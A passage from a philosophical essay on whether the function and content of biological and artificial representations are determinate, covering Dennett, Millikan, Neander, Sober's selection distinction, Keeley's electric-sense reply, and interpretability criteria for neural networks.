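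2. Someone moves the machine to Panama. Standard vending machines can't tell US quarters from the quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984, because American mints made them from the same stock. In Panama, accepting a quarter-balboa is correct and accepting a US quarter is a mistake.
3. Nothing inside the detector has changed. What state Q means must therefore depend on what people use the detector for.
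4. Animals, including humans, are also products of a design process, natural selection. The meaning of their internal states depends on that process in the same way.
5. Natural selection has no intentions and leaves no manual. Biologists have to work out what an organ is for by assuming that it is well designed and asking what it would be good for.
6. Sometimes this gives more than one good answer. The panda's "thumb" is a wrist bone that evolution turned into something like a thumb. Dennett holds that it is no more really a wrist bone than it is a thumb.
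7. When more than one answer has good support, no deeper fact makes one of them right. If no deeper fact settles what a thing is for, none settles what its states mean.

Dennett agreed with Millikan about when the detector's function changes. If the holder of Panama's Pepsi-Cola franchise picked the machine because it accepts quarter-balboas, then detecting them became its function, and it correctly detected the first one it accepted. If the machine reached Panama by mistake, its first acceptance there had no meaning.

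Later in the essay, Dennett weakened even this. The franchise-holder might be a fool, and the choice is another historical event that needs interpreting. Someone who tries to make a pocket watch may produce a useless watch that is a superb paperweight, and in Dennett's view the maker's intention doesn't settle which it is.

Many philosophers accept all this for vending machines but reject step 4. Dennett counts Jerry Fodor, John Searle and Fred Dretske among his opponents. They hold that a machine's states have only derived intentionality (borrowed meaning), while human thoughts have original intentionality (meaning that isn't borrowed). *Why I’m Not a Content Pragmatist* treats these as separate problems, one about how meaning passes from one thing to another and the other about how meaning arose at all.

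Dennett replied with a thought experiment in which you want to sleep until 2401 and build a robot to carry and protect you. The robot has to find energy, make plans and form alliances with other robots without your help. His opponents must say that the robot's states still have only the meaning they derive from your purposes. But biologists such as Richard Dawkins describe animals as survival machines for genes, so human thoughts would have only derived meaning too.

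This is a good argument that human thoughts got their meaning from a process that doesn't think, but it doesn't show that the process left their meaning unsettled. That claim depends on steps 5 to 7, and the absence of a manual is not enough to establish it, because something can be true without anyone having written it down.

### Missing evidence and missing facts

Evidence underdetermines a claim when it fits a rival claim equally well. One of the two may still be true, and more evidence could show which. A question is indeterminate when no fact makes one answer right, so more evidence cannot settle it.

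In the early 1960s, researchers could cite real responses in favour of touch, temperature, salinity and electric fields as the stimulus for the shark's ampullae. Taken literally, step 7 implies that there was no right answer at the time, and that Kalmijn's experiments created one instead of finding it. Dennett presumably meant cases in which the rival answers would still be equally good once all the evidence was in. But he was not always clear about how common he thought these cases were. Millikan points out in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* that Dennett moves between saying that there may be no deeper facts about meaning and saying that there are none.

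In one of Dennett's examples, a people who know no chemistry use the word "glug" for an invisible, explosive gas in their marshes, which has always been methane. A visitor shows them acetylene, a related gas, and they call it glug too. Nothing in their past behaviour decides whether "glug" means methane or any gas of that family. Dennett claims that there is no answer for them or anyone else to discover.

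The same thing can happen in the three-unit network. Each picture has two properties, *s* for a stripe and *d* for darkness, each of which is 1 or 0. In all the training pictures, the stripes were dark and the blanks were light, so *s* and *d* were always equal. Training rewarded the network when its output matched *s*, and produced a unit A that copies *d*. This example leaves out B and C, so the output is A.

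| Picture | Seen in training | A | If A is for detecting stripes | If A is for detecting darkness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark stripe | Yes | 1 | Correct | Correct |
| Light blank | Yes | 0 | Correct | Correct |
| Dark blob | No | 1 | False alarm | Correct |
| Pale stripe | No | 0 | Miss | Correct |

Before anyone shows the network a dark blob or a pale stripe, the evidence is consistent with more than one account of what makes A fire. Showing it both pictures resolves this, because A fires for the blob and not for the pale stripe, but leaves open whether firing at the blob is an error. The experimenter now knows the wiring, the training pictures and every response, and these facts fit both of the last two columns.

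An engineer who wanted a stripe detector would call A's response to anything else an error, just as an American drinks company would if its machine accepted a slug. If A were instead a cell in a toad, and dark stripes had been the only food its ancestors met, there would be no designer whose intentions could settle whether the response was an error.

We could also say that A is for detecting "a dark stripe or a dark blob". Then firing at the blob is correct, and we can remove any other apparent error by adding another item to the list. Philosophers, following Fodor, call this the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) describes it as the problem of explaining how a representation can have a definite content when things outside that content also cause it.

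Dennett's own version uses the frog that Lettvin and colleagues studied. When a frog swallows a lead pellet, the signal from its eye to its brain is wrong if it means "fly", but not if it means "dark moving patch". He also discusses the special circuits that many animals have for detecting left-right symmetry. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg suggested that, before there were buildings, almost the only thing with this symmetry was another animal facing you. The circuit might therefore be for detecting symmetry, or for detecting that something is looking at you. Dennett thought that the second description captured the point of the circuit, but that no principle made it the only correct one.

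### Millikan's appeal to selection history

Millikan agrees with Dennett that natural selection is the source of biological purposes, but she thinks this is a reason to expect most of those purposes to be definite. On her theory, an organ's function depends on past events, which happened in a definite way even if biologists have lost most of the evidence about them.

Her account deals fairly well with the panda's thumb. If natural selection now maintains the bone in its present form because pandas grip with it, then gripping is its function now, whatever it was for earlier. During the change, selection probably favoured it for both uses. Any uncertainty about exactly when the function changed is temporary and, in her view, not very interesting. Dennett would have needed a case with two competing answers about the same organ's function at the same time.

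Millikan traces her disagreement with Dennett to his reliance on the philosophers W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson. On their view, an interpreter works out all of a person's beliefs together. The interpreter can read one belief differently if they also read others differently to compensate, so several complete interpretations may fit the person equally well. Millikan doubts that this is true even of people. She is sure it isn't true of natural selection, which makes no inferences and has no web of beliefs to reinterpret.

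The problem also arises without any beliefs, in an argument Dennett quotes from the philosopher Alexander Rosenberg, who accepted that function is indeterminate. Selection acts on body parts together, as a whole organism, so a biologist could assign a different purpose to one part, adjust the purposes of the others to compensate, and arrive at the same fitness. A partial answer in Millikan's essay is that evolution typically improves particular parts for particular roles over many generations. A long series of changes that all make an eye focus better is hard to explain if the eye is not for seeing. This answer works less well for parts whose history shows no such series.

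Millikan accepts some indeterminacy, but thinks it is confined to particular cases. The peacock's tail is a compromise between flying and attracting mates. A sense organ could likewise be under selection pressure to carry two slightly different kinds of information, which would make its signals ambiguous between them.

She also accepts some indeterminacy in the frog's case. She rules out "little black speck" and "shadow crossing the retina", because being a speck or casting a shadow plays no part in how a flick of the tongue leads to the next generation of frogs. That leaves "fly", "nutrition for a frog" and some particular set of proteins, and she says there is probably no principled way to choose among them. She and Dennett still disagree about the speck, but her position on the remaining candidates is hard to distinguish from his.

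On her approach, A's firing in response to the dark blob in the network example is an error. A's firing was useful in training because a stripe was present, and the darkness did not contribute to the reward.

### What the toad's prey cells represent

Neander used the same general approach as Millikan but reached the opposite conclusion. In her 2017 book, *A Mark of the Mental*, she defends a form of teleosemantics, which bases content on function. Egan writes in *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science* that Neander's theory covers only simple states that don't involve concepts. Collier explains in a thesis on the book that, under this theory, such a state is about whatever it has the function of being caused by.

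The toad's T5(2) cells, which fire before it turns towards prey, show the difference this makes. A small, dark object causes them to fire when it moves in the direction of its length. Its nutritional value doesn't cause them to fire, because a toad's eye can't detect nutrition. So the cells' function is to fire in response to the object's appearance, and their content is "small, dark, moving" rather than "food".

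| What happens | If the content is "food" | If the content is "small, dark, moving" (in the right shape) |
|---|---|---|
| A healthy toad turns towards a worm | Correct | Correct |
| A healthy toad turns towards a black stripe moving lengthwise | Mistaken | Correct |
| A toad with a damaged pretectum turns towards an upright stripe moving sideways | Mistaken | Mistaken |

Neander's answer is attractive partly because it makes errors coincide with malfunctions. The healthy toad's visual system does what it evolved to do when Ewert moves a stripe past it, and only the damaged one makes an error. Her answer also matches how Ewert's group explained the cells, which was by the stripe's shape and movement and not by whether it was edible.

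But her answer makes it harder to explain the toad's behaviour as a whole. The toad snaps at the stripe, gets nothing to eat and wipes its mouth, and it seems natural to say that it made a mistake about something. Collier argues that the causal theory can't fully explain behaviour, and defends a rival theory on which a state's content is whatever it has the function of varying with. A state can vary with food without being caused by it. The rival theory can give one state several contents, which Collier accepts, arguing that they explain different things.

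Everyone involved accepts the results of the toad experiments, so those results don't settle which view is right. I doubt that the views compete much as accounts of function. The heart contracts, which moves blood and so delivers oxygen, and nobody has to choose one of these as its function. In the same way, a T5(2) cell responds to a certain kind of shape and thereby helps the toad catch food. We have to choose only when we ask about content, because the healthy toad was mistaken under one description but not the other.

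### Sober's distinction between selection for and selection of

Philosophers who want a single answer often borrow the distinction between "selection for" and "selection of" from Elliott Sober's 1984 book *The Nature of Selection*. Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, explains it with Sober's example of a child's toy. The toy is a cylinder divided by two layers with holes, and the holes in the upper layer are bigger. It contains small red balls, medium blue balls and large yellow balls. After shaking, all the red balls are at the bottom.

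The balls the toy selected were both red and small, but it selected them for being small. A small ball of another colour would still have reached the bottom, and a large red one would not. Sober calls this selection *of* redness and selection *for* smallness.

Supporters of teleosemantics apply this to the frog. Frogs would not have evolved to snap at black dots if the dots had not come with flies, and they would have evolved to detect red triangles if flies had looked like red triangles. It seems to follow that evolution selected the frog's visual system for detecting flies, and that detecting black dots was just the means.

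One reason to distrust this argument is that, as Artiga reports, people have used it to conclude variously that frogs represent flies, food, or something like nutritious flies. In 1995, Goode and Griffiths extended it by arguing that frogs would also not have evolved to catch flies if flies had been food but had not increased frogs' fitness. By that reasoning, every representation in every animal means "fitness-enhancing thing", which is absurd.

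Goode and Griffiths thought the mistake was to treat properties at different levels as alternatives. Describing a surface as red rules out describing it as blue, but not as coloured, because being red is one way of being coloured. They suggested that population genetics, ecology and neuroanatomy could each describe the frog's state in its own terms, and called the result "a genuine indeterminacy but a harmless one".

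Artiga disagrees with both sides. He points out that a red ball has to be coloured, whereas a fly doesn't have to be food or improve a frog's fitness. The properties in dispute are therefore different, and the comparison with red and coloured fails. He also objects that if the content of a frog's state depends on which science the observer is doing, the theory no longer meets teleosemantics' aim of explaining content in terms of natural facts.

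He objects that the original argument misapplies Sober's test. With the toy, we change one property of the ball, keep everything else the same, and see whether the ball still ends up at the bottom. With the frog, changing any of the properties changes the outcome. If flies had not been black dots, frogs with the present visual system would have starved, and they would also have starved if black dots had not been flies. Both properties helped cause the outcome, and Sober's test can't choose between two causes because it only separates causes from properties that accompany them.

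The network example has the same structure. Unit A copies darkness, and training kept it because its output matched the label for stripes.

| Change to the training pictures | What A does | Would training have kept A? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Fires for dark stripes | Yes |
| The stripes are pale | Never fires for a stripe | No |
| The dark pictures have no stripes | Fires when the label is 0 | No |

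Training needed both properties to produce this unit, so the test gives no reason to prefer one of them.

One could relax the test and ask what kind of unit training would have produced instead. Artiga thinks this makes content depend on the wrong things. To decide whether frogs represent flies or a protein that flies contain, we would have to ask what frogs would have evolved to catch if flies had lacked the protein. The answer might depend on whether the other animals that contained the protein were poisonous or too fast to catch, and it is very hard to see why that should affect what a frog's brain represents today.

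In *Against Darwinism*, Fodor made a related point about the phrase "selected for". Even if all the flies in a place are black specks and all the black specks are flies, selection for catching flies is not the same as selection for catching black specks. So the fact that catching flies helped frogs doesn't tell us which kind of selection took place. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* cites 14 works that have tried to solve this problem, but still treats it as open before offering its own solution.

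### Keeley's reply from the electric sense

Most of these replies try to derive a single answer from evolutionary history. Keeley (1999), in *Fixing content and function in neurobiological systems*, examines how biologists reach agreement about function, using the electric sense as his case. Nobody had imagined such a sense a century earlier, but by the time he wrote, biologists widely accepted that sharks, rays, many bony fish and some amphibians have it. He argues that this agreement required ethology, behavioural analysis, neuroscience and evolutionary biology, and that none of them would have been enough alone.

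In a shorter history of the subject, Keeley explains why behaviour was not enough to show that catfish have an electric sense. Parker and van Heusen reported in 1917 that catfish react to metal rods at a distance, and they got the same reactions with electrodes. They did not claim to have found an electric sense, because the current might have been overstimulating the fish's taste buds, as a 9-volt battery does to a human tongue.

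Keeley holds that an animal has an electric sense only if it has an organ dedicated and tuned to electricity. People can detect strong acid by the damage it does to them, but it would be absurd to say they have an acid sense. Theodore Bullock and colleagues supplied the missing evidence for weakly electric fish in 1961. They recorded from the fish's nerves, whose activity changed when an object that conducted or blocked electricity passed nearby. Touching the skin with a brush or a weak current of water, at strengths the fish would meet in nature, had no significant effect.

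According to Keeley, Dennett finds indeterminacy because he relies on "logical adaptationism", a method that draws evidence from only one of the fields in neuroethology. Amundson's commentary *Logical adaptationism* (1988) had used the phrase a decade earlier. The description fits Dennett's essay, which recommends inferring a thing's function from what it is good at, assuming that it is well designed, and gives less weight to how it came about. This method often leaves several possible answers, as recordings alone did for the ampullae.

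Keeley concludes that Dennett faces a dilemma. If Dennett keeps logical adaptationism, he can keep the indeterminacy, but his argument doesn't apply to what biologists do, because they don't work that way. If he instead adopts adaptationism as biologists practise it, as one part of a larger investigation, no strong claim of indeterminacy follows.

This is a convincing reply to the coarse question of whether the ampullae are for sensing touch, temperature or electric fields. Each answer had some support, and combining several kinds of evidence established that sharks use the organ to sense electric fields. If Dennett's argument implied that there was no fact about this, that would count against his argument.

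The evidence doesn't settle the more fine-grained question of what the electric sense's signal means. When Kalmijn's sharks dug up his electrodes, the sense was mistaken if its signal meant "prey", but not if it meant "electric field". Nerve recordings support "electric field", feeding experiments support "prey", and both descriptions are true of what the organ helps the shark do.

Broader evidence does rule out some candidates. The electric sense has other uses, such as finding mates, so "prey" is too narrow for the organ as a whole, though it might still be right for a cell further along that only triggered bites. But "electric field" and "nearby animal" both cover all the uses that biologists have confirmed, and it is hard to think of an experiment that would favour one of them as the organ's content.

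Dennett could also object that his coin detector example doesn't depend on missing evidence. We can know the detector's physics, its complete history and everything its owners have said, and still have no answer about the first coin it accepts after arriving in Panama by accident. Evidence from another discipline wouldn't help. The best response is that organs are rarely in this position, because natural selection has usually maintained them for some use over many generations.

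Keeley accepts that claims about content and function are uncertain and that the evidence underdetermines them. He concludes only that there is not enough reason to believe in indeterminacy as an additional problem. This puts the burden of proof on Dennett, which seems fair for claims about what an organ does. For claims about content, however, the example of the shark's electric sense is not enough to rebut Dennett's case from the frog and the toad.

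### Theories of function and trained networks

The frog is still a standard example in this debate. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares ideas of representation in philosophy, neuroscience, cognitive science and computer science, cites the 1959 recordings and Millikan's 2024 article *Teleosemantics and the Frogs*. Several recent authors have asked whether the same theories apply to language models.

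One obstacle is that language models did not evolve. *The Concept of Representation in ML* suggests using the philosopher Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory, which relaxes many of the evolutionary requirements. The paper also takes from teleosemantics the idea that a representation's function depends partly on the later parts of the system that use it, not only on what causes it.

Training leaves a better record than evolution, but even a complete record can fail to settle a component's function. Dretske proposed that a state can get its content from learning: it acquires the function of indicating something during a learning period, and can be mistaken only afterwards. Fodor objected that nothing marks the moment when an animal stops learning. Many networks do have such a moment, because training ends and the weights stay fixed. The network with the dark stripes had a clear end to its training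 and a complete record of it, but the record contained no dark blobs or pale stripes. Because darkness and stripes always occurred together in training, the record can't settle which of them a state had the function of indicating.

*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that teleosemantics can explain what a state means within a system that already uses contents, but not how a system comes to use contents. For a network, this would leave open when during training a unit starts to represent something rather than only varying with the input.

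Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, tried to turn the philosophical idea into something researchers can test. She proposed three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property Z when a model does a task:

- Information: the activations carry information about Z.
- Use: the model uses that information to do the task.
- Misrepresentation: it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent Z.

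She connected these to probing and other interpretability methods. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) follows her in linking probes to information, using the Othello model as its example. It also explains why information, on Dretske's well-known definition, is not enough. A state can carry the information that there is a fire only if there is a fire, so a state that merely carried information could never be wrong.

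Unit B in the original three-unit network carries perfect information about the stripe but has no effect on the output, so it fails Harding's criterion of use. Ablation and patching test whether a network uses the information that can be read from a component. Harding's criteria are therefore a useful guide to which experiments are needed to support a claim about representation.

They help less in choosing between two properties that always occurred together. In the dark-stripe network, a probe trained on the original pictures reads stripes and darkness from A equally well, and changing A changes the output whether we call the property stripes or darkness. The misrepresentation criterion favours stripes, because A copies darkness exactly in this idealised network and so can never be wrong about it, but can be wrong about stripes. In a real network, noise or damage could make A wrong about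 either, and the criterion would no longer distinguish the two properties.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that the criteria for recognising representations don't need to include misrepresentation. Harding, like Shea, wants representation to explain why a system succeeds and misrepresentation to explain why it fails, but the paper argues that neither explains anything alone. It also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task. If activations represent a word's part of speech only relative to one task, researchers who find them learn less about what the model will do elsewhere.

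The second objection has some force, since researchers often want to know whether a direction found on one set of prompts plays the same role on others. But naming the task keeps a claim within what the experiment tested. Wang and colleagues tested their name mover heads mainly on one kind of sentence, so a claim limited to that task is easier to defend than one about everything the heads do.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) keeps the requirement that misrepresentation be possible, and cites Dennett's earlier view that a state's content depends on its function in the system. The paper considers a network that an algorithm describes almost perfectly. If one of the algorithm's variables stands for a property of the input, the cases where the network departs from the algorithm are natural candidates for misrepresentation.

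This gives researchers a concrete way to define an error, but they still have to choose the algorithm. An algorithm that reports darkness matches the dark-stripe network on all four kinds of picture. One that reports stripes matches it on only two, so the network's responses to the other two count as errors. If researchers always prefer the closest match, they will choose an algorithm under which the network makes no errors, which is the disjunction problem again. To prefer the stripe algorithm, they need a reason from outside the network's present behaviour, such as what the training labels recorded or what the engineer wanted.
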